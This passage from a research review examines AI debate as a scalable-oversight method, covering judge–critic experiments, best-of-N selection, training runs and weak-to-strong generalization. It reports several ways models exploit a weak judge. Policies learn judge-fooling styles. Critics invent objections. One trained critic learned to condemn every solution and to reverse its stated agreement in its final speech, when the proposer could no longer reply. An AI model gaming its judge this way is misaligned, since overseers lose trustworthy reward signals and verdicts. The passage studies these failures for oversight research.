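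The value of criticism depends on whether the critic knows something about the solution that the judge doesn't. Every debater in the experiment was better at checking a solution than at producing one, including those whose criticism didn't help, so it isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving.

Where debate helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that the critic's accuracy limits the judge's. The critics endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases, depending on the pairing. The rate of invented objections to correct solutions was at most 1.7% on the logic puzzles but 3.0% to 10.7% on code. A made-up account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge that doesn't run the program.

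### A judge that checks

The other condition is that the judge treats the criticism as a claim to test. In one example from the larger Qwen pairing, the problem was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total $s$, or to report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program rejected low totals only if they were below $n$. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the problem's sample inputs, found that they worked, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. The judge then made up its own three-node case, worked out that the subtree sizes must add up to at least $3+1+1=5$, found that the program would accept an impossible total, and rejected it.

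The gpt-oss judge accepted an incorrect program with a stated confidence of 0.99, even though the critic had correctly pointed out that the program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input $n=0$. The judge had produced a table showing that the program had a special rule for $n=0$, but the program contained no such rule.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and mark whether each judge had checked anything itself. The reported rates cover only correct verdicts. The three judges that benefited from debate checked in 78% to 100% of cases, regardless of what they had read. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases under consultancy, 31% in full debate, and 16% when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening. The smallest Qwen judge checked in 61% to 67% of cases without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic instead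 of checking.

The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the one about the critic. No person checked the Opus ratings, and a judge can write out a derivation and still follow the critic. The June update suggests that the larger Qwen judge did this. Its recall (the share of cases it gets right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because critics go wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues themselves now think the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check everything independently. If so, a debate label is close to a copy of the critic's opinion, and developers might get much of the benefit by asking the critic directly.

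The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three of the five pairings and both failed in the other two. No pairing combined a good critic with a careless judge, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a critic from another company would expose.

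The update added competition mathematics, where the results were more mixed. Debate beat consultancy with the larger Qwen models (0.690 against 0.535) and, this time, with gpt-oss (0.746 against 0.682). But debate beat showing the judge the solution alone only with the larger Qwen models. The smallest Qwen judge scored 0.625 with the solution alone and 0.575 with full debate. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone. The proposer's defence lowered that score, and debate brought it back to about the same level.

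### Rebuttals

In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with the full debate as with the critic's opening alone on 94% to 99% of problems. Rebuttals did change the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts, from rejection to acceptance in 104 cases and from acceptance to rejection in 28, but its macro-F1 did not improve.

On code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the smaller one, so the gain from debate doesn't come only from giving the judge more to read.

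For the larger Qwen models, dropping the rebuttals and keeping only the critic's opening cut the cost of a label from about 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents, not counting the cost of writing the solution. At those prices, labelling the 128,000 answers of a small training run like those of Egashira and colleagues would cost about $7,600 with full debate or $2,700 with the opening only. With Claude Opus on logic puzzles, the same number of labels would cost roughly $200,000 with full debate or $97,000 with the opening only. Rebuttals may still be worth paying for if developers train the debaters, which this experiment did not test.

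### The judge's prompt

The original instructions told the judge to work through an example before deciding, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Under these instructions, the judge sometimes invented a failing input. In one case, both debaters rightly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code explicitly prevented.

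Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and ran the larger Qwen judge again. They also tried a stronger judge, the same 122B model that was debating.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Full debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

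Debate scored about the same every time, while consultancy improved. The original instructions had made the judge do worse in consultancy, which accounted for nearly half of the 14-point gain. The fairer estimate for this pairing is therefore 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues did not rerun the two logic pairings with simpler instructions, so those gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points may be inflated in the same way.

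Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, perhaps partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

The stability of the debate scores across prompts is an advantage, since a developer without an answer key can't tell which prompt is best. The results with the stronger judge are less encouraging. The critic adds little when the judge is equally capable, and a developer who can use that judge may not need the debate.

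Developers could also add more judges. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among people who had read a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of their panels of language models improved significantly in accuracy, even with more members. When similar judges discussed the debate before deciding, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in more varied panels.

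### A critic that is free to agree

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also made a more basic objection, that the setup isn't adversarial debate. The critic decides whether the solution is correct and tells the judge its verdict and reasons. The researcher called this "a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary AI judge with extra steps, and argued that scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial setting.

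Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They also described rewards that might make the format work as a game in training. If the critic disagrees with the proposer, one wins and the other loses. If they agree, both are penalized if they are wrong and get nothing if they are right. They plan to train models on this version and on the zero-sum one.

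Because the critic can concede, these results are only limited evidence about Google DeepMind's scheme, where the critic attacks every solution. The larger Qwen critic agreed with about 95% of correct solutions and 27% of wrong ones, so a judge could label solutions well from the word "agree" or "disagree" alone. When the critic always objects, the judge has to work out from the objection itself whether it is sound, which the gpt-oss judge failed to do.

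*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial debate has a basic tension because it gives models an incentive to persuade the judge. A critic that is free to agree with the proposer has less reason to invent objections. But under the paper's proposed rewards, it would also have a reason to agree whenever it expects the judge to side with the proposer, even if it has found a real flaw.

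### Answers that no policy has optimised

Every solution in these tests came from a model that had never trained against the judge, so the measured error rates apply to mistakes that models make by accident. The code test contained about 257 wrong solutions from the larger Qwen model. If 1% of them had shared a style that the judge nearly always accepts, as in the example of the invented authority, that style would have appeared two or three times. Among the wrong answers to 120 logic puzzles, it would probably not have appeared. A policy trained on the verdicts could learn to write almost all its answers in that style.

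Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate for rewards. That would catch a pairing like gpt-oss on code. But the result applies only to the policy at the time of the test, so developers would have to repeat the test as the policy learns which flaws the critic overlooks. They also need labelled questions that resemble the unlabelled ones.

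In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a reader proposed a harsher test. Researchers would train a consultant to be convincing but slightly bad, to see whether the good results were luck or the reward really encourages honesty. An easier version would sample eight arguments for each of two answers and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. The reader thought this somewhat unrealistic, because it is a little like assuming the consultant can predict the judge perfectly, which current models can't do. However, a policy that receives the judge's verdict on thousands of its own answers might learn to predict the judge.

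## Experiments that select answers by debate score

Best-of-N selection applies some of the pressure that training on verdicts would put on the judge, but takes less compute than training. Researchers sample N answers to a question, have the judge score them, and check the highest-scoring one against the answer key. If accuracy rises with N, training on the same scores would probably improve accuracy too, at least at first. If accuracy falls while the scores rise, training would teach the model to exploit the judge's errors. Because no weights change, researchers can run the test on commercial models they couldn't train.

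Selection also depends on how well the judge ranks answers to the same question, and a judge can do this poorly even if its scores agree well with an answer key overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions, without a debate. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the top-scoring answer achieved 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Much of the overall agreement came from questions whose answers were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

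Ties made this worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and two answers to the same question tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 21.1% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflated both figures. The result favours preference pairs, but only for ranking a fixed set of answers. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy in training hacked a judge faster when the judge compared pairs.

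### A debate tree with invented numbers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, extended best-of-N selection to debate in 2026. In its experiments the policy's answer opens the debate, and the same model writes the answers, the critiques and any rebuttals. A weaker judge reads the question, an answer and a critique, and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", as a share of the total for both words. This avoids most ties. The procedure works from the end of the debate back to the answer:

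1. Sample a pool of answers and a pool of critiques for each answer.
2. Have the judge score every answer with each of its critiques.
3. For each answer, give more weight to the critiques that lower its score most, and take the weighted average.
4. Select among the answers, favouring those with the highest averages.
5. Use the answer key to calculate how often the selected answer is correct.

Here is a small tree with three answers to one question and three critiques of each. All the scores are invented.

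| Answer | Judge alone | After each critique | Average of the three | Critic picks the better of two | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| B (correct) | 0.75 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Without a critique, the judge prefers A. A still scores slightly higher when the critic picks a critique at random, because two of the critiques of A miss its flaw. If the critic draws two critiques and uses the more damaging one, B scores higher. Optimising the critic can also do harm. If one persuasive but false objection had cut B's score to 0.20, using the most damaging critique of each answer would make A score higher again.

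The strength of the selection is adjustable. Rank the $N$ answers in the pool from the lowest score ($r=1$) to the highest ($r=N$), draw $n$ of them with replacement, and keep the best. The answer with rank $r$ wins with probability

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no drawn answer ranks above $r$, and the second removes the cases in which every drawn answer ranks below it. In the example, one draw gives each answer a one-in-three chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top answer is selected 98% of the time and the second 2%. Optimising against the judge alone therefore cuts accuracy from 33% to 2%, while adding the critic that picks from two raises it to 98%. The critic's weights come from the same formula with the ranking reversed. Researchers can vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately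 because one pool is enough to calculate the results for every setting.

### Code, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning turned off to save money, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500.

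As in Google DeepMind's scheme, the critic had to attack every answer, and its prompt forbade it to concede.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge without a critic isn't always a bad source of reward. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs, lowering win rates and raising accuracy.

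Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and increased the proposer's win rate, possibly because the rebuttals persuaded the judge to accept faulty proofs.

Some of the gain might come from generating more text. To check this, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean. With the extra thinking, selecting answers against the judge alone still led to over-optimisation in two of the three domains. Letting the judge reason before its verdict, tested only on LiveCodeBench, helped mainly when there was no critic.

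The questions were chosen to be hard for Sonnet, which had solved each one in one to four of eight attempts. This left room for improvement but also for hacking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, points out that the share of answers a judge accepts can exceed the share that are correct by at most the share that are wrong. If a policy is right 90% of the time, the judge's acceptance rate can therefore exceed the policy's accuracy by at most ten points. Arcadia Alignment repeated the test on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time, and found similar trends, with a larger gain from rebuttals on the puzzles.

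### Why picking the harshest critique made no difference

Having the critic choose the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed the proposer's accuracy compared with an unoptimised critic. Choosing the best rebuttals also made little difference. On average, then, the trees in the experiment didn't behave like the invented tree, where a better choice of critique changed the winner.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that optimising the critic helps. Even a perfect critic can't improve a choice between two wrong answers, so it can do little when there is little selection among the answers. The answers' ranking also hardly changes when there is little selection among the critiques. Strong selection could have a larger effect, but it puts most of the weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates too noisy to detect a small gain. The benefit might also appear only after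 the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary critic. A few of the accuracy curves were starting to bend down, which may have been the start of this exploitation.

The comparison also helps the unoptimised critic a lot by averaging each answer's score over all 50 critiques, so a critique that misses the flaw or invents one has little influence. In a follow-up analysis that separated the two ways of using extra critiques, averaging over them had a large effect, while searching for the most damaging one had almost none, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

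A training run that holds only one debate per answer gets a much noisier score. Kenton and colleagues use eight votes per debate, but this doesn't fix the problem because all eight judges read the same critique. Averaging over several critiques might be a better use of the budget than collecting more votes.

The transcripts show what the judge responds to. One programming problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting from the centre. Sonnet's program used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which Sonnet had checked only against the sample in the problem. In a weak critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, calculated 6, found that the formula also gives 6, and called the match accidental. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried the same input, calculated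 4, and declared the formula wrong, and the judge gave the program 0.0.

Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the critic's arithmetic is wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one of the two ends and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The program also fails on that input, so the verdict was right. However, a critic chosen for its effect on this judge could presumably use an equally confident miscalculation against a correct program.

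Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, where stronger critiques were better at calculating numerical counterexamples. It lowered accuracy on another, about how much a factory can produce with machines bought on a fixed budget, where even the strongest critique failed to find an input that broke the program. Turning off reasoning probably made the critics weaker. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, by which time the judge was less likely to accept it.

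### Image debates with adjustable pressure

Researchers have also rebuilt the 2018 image experiment to vary the pressure more precisely. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. The proposer names what the image shows, such as a digit or an item of clothing. In consultancy, the proposer also picks all 4 cells. In debate, a critic picks 2 of them to make the judge doubt the proposer's answer. The players are untrained search procedures that look for the best move against the judge.

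The researchers weakened players with a quantiliser, which ranks the available moves and picks at random from a top fraction of them. A player that picks from the top 1% is strong. When the quantiliser picks from all the moves, the cells are random, and the proposer names the class with the highest average score over every possible set of four cells.

The table gives the percentage of images that the proposer named correctly against a frozen judge trained only on randomly chosen cells. In the whitened versions, the researchers removed simple statistical differences between the classes.

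| Images | Random cells | Consultancy at full strength | Debate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Stronger consultants found unusual combinations of cells that misled the classifier, and their answers got worse. A critic prevented most of that decline. But even at the best matched strength, debate beat random cells by less than three points on every set of images. Debate mainly kept the proposer from exploiting the judge's rare mistakes, and averaging over many sets of cells does this just as well. Similarly, averaging over critiques produced most of the gain on code and puzzles. Random evidence won't always be as useful as it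 is for pictures, where random cells give the judge some information, because random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

The researchers then kept retraining the judge on the cells the players were currently choosing and the correct labels. When this judge could also see the class the proposer had named, debate's advantage disappeared. On MNIST, the proposer was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% of the time in two-turn debates, depending on the scoring rule. On whitened FashionMNIST, it was right 75.5% of the time in consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% of the time in two-turn debates. Longer debates, in which the players took turns revealing single cells, did worse.

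So debate may help a frozen judge partly by protecting it when it doesn't know how the players chose the evidence. The judges in the tests on code, puzzles and proofs were also frozen. Developers could train a judge only on questions with known answers and would have to hope that its skill carried over to the rest. The players in the image experiment couldn't argue, so it doesn't test whether explanations help a judge that lacks the computing power to work something out.

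One version of the retrained judge learned only to classify the proposer's claim as correct or incorrect, which is the verdict that most language-model experiments use. With ten of the thirteen judges trained this way, the proposer's accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even though the judges' training loss fell steadily. This may be because a judge can do well by rejecting every claim once most claims are wrong, and the proposer then gets no more reward for a correct claim than for a wrong one.

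With the frozen judge, a stronger critic generally made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate but the judge's own reading of the cells less accurate. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that, with language models, the policy can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge scores correct answers higher on average. Researchers who test only label accuracy could therefore reject a protocol that trains a model to answer well.

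### How selection differs from training

Debate researchers disagree about how closely best-of-N selection approximates reinforcement learning. In an online discussion, one called the approximation really good, while another thought it was reasonable only for moderate amounts of training.

Selecting the best of $n$ answers applies limited pressure, because it can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. In the earlier example, the wrong style that the judge favours made up 0.5% of the policy's answers at the start. Best-of-10 selection could raise this to at most 5%, while long training could raise it to nearly 100%. A researcher who saw accuracy improve under best-of-10 selection would therefore have little warning that it would later collapse in training.

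Arcadia Alignment argues that the pressure is still enough to be informative, because win rates moved by more than 20 points and some judge hacking was already visible. It also relies on Gao and colleagues' finding that true quality follows a similar curve under selection and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning going further along it. Arcadia Alignment therefore considers whether accuracy is rising or falling more informative than how high it gets. However, Gao and colleagues' experiments had no critic, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

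An experiment without debate somewhat supports using selection as an early warning. Zhou limited the reasoning of small Qwen3 models to keep their accuracy low, then trained them on their own judgements of their answers to school mathematics problems. In the main test, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou found the same pattern without training, using best-of-N selection on code and competition mathematics.

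But training also changed the wrong answers. The original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and about 90% afterwards. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them. Selection can pick the most convincing errors from a pool, but it can't make the model write more convincing ones.

Selection also treats every question separately. If a phrase fools the judge on one programming problem, selection favours the answers that contain it, but the phrase becomes no more common in answers to the next problem. In training, the policy could learn to use it everywhere. Training can spread good habits too, so selection can't show whether a policy would learn to check later schedules in every lease. Arcadia Alignment lists this lack of spread between questions as a limitation and plans to compare its results with full training runs.

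For now, it treats success under selection as necessary, but not sufficient, for training to work. Success under selection may not be necessary, though, because selection doesn't improve the critic. On the factory problem, none of the sampled critiques contained a working counterexample, so choosing among them couldn't help. A critic that had learned to construct counterexamples by training on thousands of other problems might find one.

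## Training experiments outside Google DeepMind

For the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Google DeepMind used its own models and a proprietary training algorithm. The closest outside test is a set of small training runs that a team of safety researchers described in a 2026 progress update. As in Google DeepMind's setup, one model learns both debating roles and its answer opens the debate.

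### Better answers under a worse judge

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, by self-play on the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the short form of the debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic criticized it. In the long form, the proposer then replied and the critic responded once more. The researchers compared both forms with consultancy and RLVR.

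Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates each. For each role, the algorithm subtracted the average reward over a problem's eight debates from each individual reward. The researchers estimated that 100 steps of the long form cost about $250, or half a cent per debate, excluding the judge's costs.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than consultancy and worse than RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart, because this judge could already separate correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. The size of debate's lead over consultancy means little, because the results come from a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

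After about 50 steps of the long debate, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, repetitive language, even when it had found no error. It also learned to say in its first speech that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the increase was slower.

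The researchers blame the rules of the debate. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these fixes would keep working or whether subtler failures would replace this one.

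The policy's answers kept improving anyway. One possible explanation is that the judge became harsher towards all answers but continued to accept correct ones more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of the policy's answers are correct, and early in training the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then 84% of its verdicts are right. If it later accepts only 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, 43% of its verdicts are right, which is worse than chance. But the algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem, so the general fall in acceptance cancels out. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 50 to 25 percentage points but stays positive, so the policy still learns to favour correct answers, only more slowly.

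This explanation still needs a test. Researchers could save the model at several points in training, have the judge rule on correct and wrong answers to the same problems, and check that it always accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. They would also have to rule out that the answers improved because the same weights were practising criticism, for example by giving the critic its own weights. Even if the explanation is right, the policy would stop learning if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, because correct and wrong answers would then be accepted equally often.

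A general fall in acceptance would do more damage if developers trained a reward model on verdicts from the whole run. With the invented numbers, a wrong answer from early in training has a 40% chance of acceptance, while a correct answer from later has a 30% chance. A reward model trained on these pooled verdicts could learn to score the early style of wrong answer above later correct answers. Developers could avoid this by having one fixed critic and judge label all the answers, or by comparing only answers debated at the same stage.

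The choice of measure also affects how these runs compare with Google DeepMind's. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC, a score for how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, and they found that debate kept the MCC stable for longer. By that definition, a steep enough fall in the Llama judge's MCC would count as reward hacking even though the answers improved. Both groups trained on mathematics with a frozen, weaker judge, and both saw critics exploit the judge. The Qwen critic did so despite a limit of 768 tokens (roughly 500 to 600 words) per speech, so a length limit like Google DeepMind's doesn't always prevent this.

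The researchers also tried debates in which each side proposes its own answer. The two sides often gave nearly the same solution, then agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Shah's recipe could have the same problem on questions where the policy nearly always gives the same answer, because the policy learns little from a pair of nearly identical answers. Developers could discard such pairs before running a debate.

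### Training with prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. Their results were negative, but the experiment was too small to support strong conclusions about the protocol.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions about long passages. A base model or a random draw supplied an answer, and the proposer had to take the claim that this answer was correct and break it into subclaims. The proposer and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and had separate weights during training. Neither learned to answer the questions.

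Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as an oracle that decided whether subclaims were true. The estimator trained at every iteration to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's label. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The proposer trained at every fifth iteration and was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct conclusions.

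Guan and Hou compared four assumptions with what happened in training:

| Assumption | What they looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Brier score | Large swings and no steady improvement |
| The proposer's arguments are stable | Whether subclaims follow from the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Each player learns to respond well to the other | The proposer's reward and its distance from the starting model | Reward near or below zero, and almost no change in the model |
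| The oracle is reliable | Agreement between repeated oracle checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

The evidence is clearest for the first and third failures. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from a larger model its probabilities were all close to 50% even though it could read the passage. The proposer's KL divergence from its starting point was almost flat, but the proposer had little opportunity to change, since updating at every fifth of 100 iterations gave it only 20 updates.

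Guan and Hou give no figures for the coherence of the subclaims or the agreement between oracle checks, and leave measuring both to future work. Coherence also differs from stability as the theorem uses it, since a coherent argument is unstable if an error in any one of its many steps makes it fail.

They conclude that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, because the incentives in the theory don't turn into something gradient descent can learn, but they list small models, little computing power and short debates among their limitations. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't learn either, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. According to the abstract, the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a proposer that barely changed.

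The experiment shows that the estimator is hard to train even with more help than the theory assumes. In the theorem, human judgement settles only the last claim of a debate, while Guan and Hou's estimator received oracle labels for its subclaims. They suggest training it on a cleaned set of subclaims until it is calibrated, before training the proposer against it. They didn't test hidden flaws or report accuracy on held-out questions, so the results don't show whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments or produces better answers.

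### A separate model trained on debate-assisted labels

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is the closest published case of using the labels to train a model that took no part in the debates. Its experiment tests whether a weak model (Qwen-7B) can supervise a stronger one (Qwen-14B) better after reading debates between copies of the stronger model.

The researchers used up to 20,000 examples from each of four datasets: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA), and human preferences between chatbot responses (AnthropicHH). They turned each dataset into a two-way classification task, such as deciding whether a given answer to a science question is correct, and split the examples in half.

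1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate each example for three turns, each defending a randomly assigned side.
2. Qwen-7B learns to classify the first half of the examples. It reads the debates and trains on the correct labels.
3. The researchers repeat this with new debates until they have four weak models.
4. The four models classify the second half, again with debates to read. The average of their probabilities becomes the label.
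5. A new copy of Qwen-14B, called the student, trains on these labels.

The debaters' weights never change, and the student has separate weights. But the student starts from the same pretrained model as the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the student is stronger than the debaters or has different knowledge.

The table gives accuracy on test questions in percent. In market-making, one model argues against the answer that the weak model initially preferred.

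| Model and source of its labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, correct labels, no debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, weak model without debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Student, market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, one weak model with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
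| Student, four weak models reading the same debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Student, four weak models reading different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Student, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which is the share of the gap between the weak model and a student with correct labels that the method closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

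On SciQ, the full method recovers $(92.6-90.0)/(93.4-90.0) = 76\%$ of the gap, compared with 44% for labels made without debate. The figures are 69% and 51% on BoolQ, and 57% and 30% on CosmosQA. Because the gaps are small, these differences amount to only 1.1 points of accuracy on SciQ, 0.7 on BoolQ and 0.6 on CosmosQA. On AnthropicHH, the share recovered rises from 35% to 70%, but this result is best ignored because even the student trained on correct labels is right only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance.

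Most of the gain comes from using several debates. With one weak model, debate improves the student by at most 0.2 points. Four weak models that read the same transcripts do hardly better than one, while four that read different transcripts add another 0.4 to 0.9 points. Averaging over many critiques helped similarly in Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment. Accuracy fell after the third debate turn because Qwen-14B struggled to follow long transcripts.

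The comparison lacks a control with four weak models that read no debates. The researchers also acknowledge that consultancy with randomly assigned answers is easy to beat. The results have no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

The labels also differ from ordinary debate verdicts in how they are produced. The weak models were trained to judge debates on thousands of examples with correct labels, while Google DeepMind's judge is a frozen model that follows a prompt. The experiment doesn't test how well the weak models judge unfamiliar questions, because both halves of the data came from the same dataset. Their labels are probabilities, which carry more information than a binary verdict. A label of 0.6, for example, shows that the weak models were unsure.

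The student is a separate model that reads a question with a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct, as a reward model does. The experiment is modest evidence that a model can learn from debate-assisted labels to judge new answers more accurately, at least on short questions. The student doesn't write answers, so the experiment doesn't test the next step, which is using a reward model to train a policy. The student also had no opportunity to hack the judge, because it trained on a fixed set of labels and had no influence on the debates.

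### Preference data from debates and discussions

Earlier work also turned debate verdicts into preference pairs, but used them to train the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer at each turn. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and marked as preferred the one that led to higher average confidence from the judge. DPO-style training on these pairs raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants produced no clear gain.

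The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the source text, which the judge couldn't read. Rebuttals seemed to matter little, since across all stages of training judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. *InspireDebate* (2025) also trains debaters with DPO, on pairs ranked by an automatic score for debate quality.

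Other researchers use "debate" to mean a cooperative discussion with no judge. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They treated the majority's final answer as correct and paired responses that reached it with responses that didn't, marking the first kind as preferred. They then trained the same model on these pairs, rather than a separate one, and it can answer alone afterwards.

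Training with DPO on labels from discussion raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH by 17.1 points. Labels from a simple vote on the first answers, without discussion, raised it by 3.7 points. The difference can't be attributed to discussion alone, because the first method also showed the model its peers' reasoning during training. With a smaller Qwen model, a different training method that used the simple vote did slightly better than discussion with DPO (18.0 points against 16.7).

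Labels from an answer key gave broadly similar results, so majority-vote labels were good enough on these problems. But none of the three copies gains by exposing a mistake that they all make. If they share a misconception, the vote labels it correct and training reinforces it. Samanta and colleagues warn that their method could amplify the model's existing biases.

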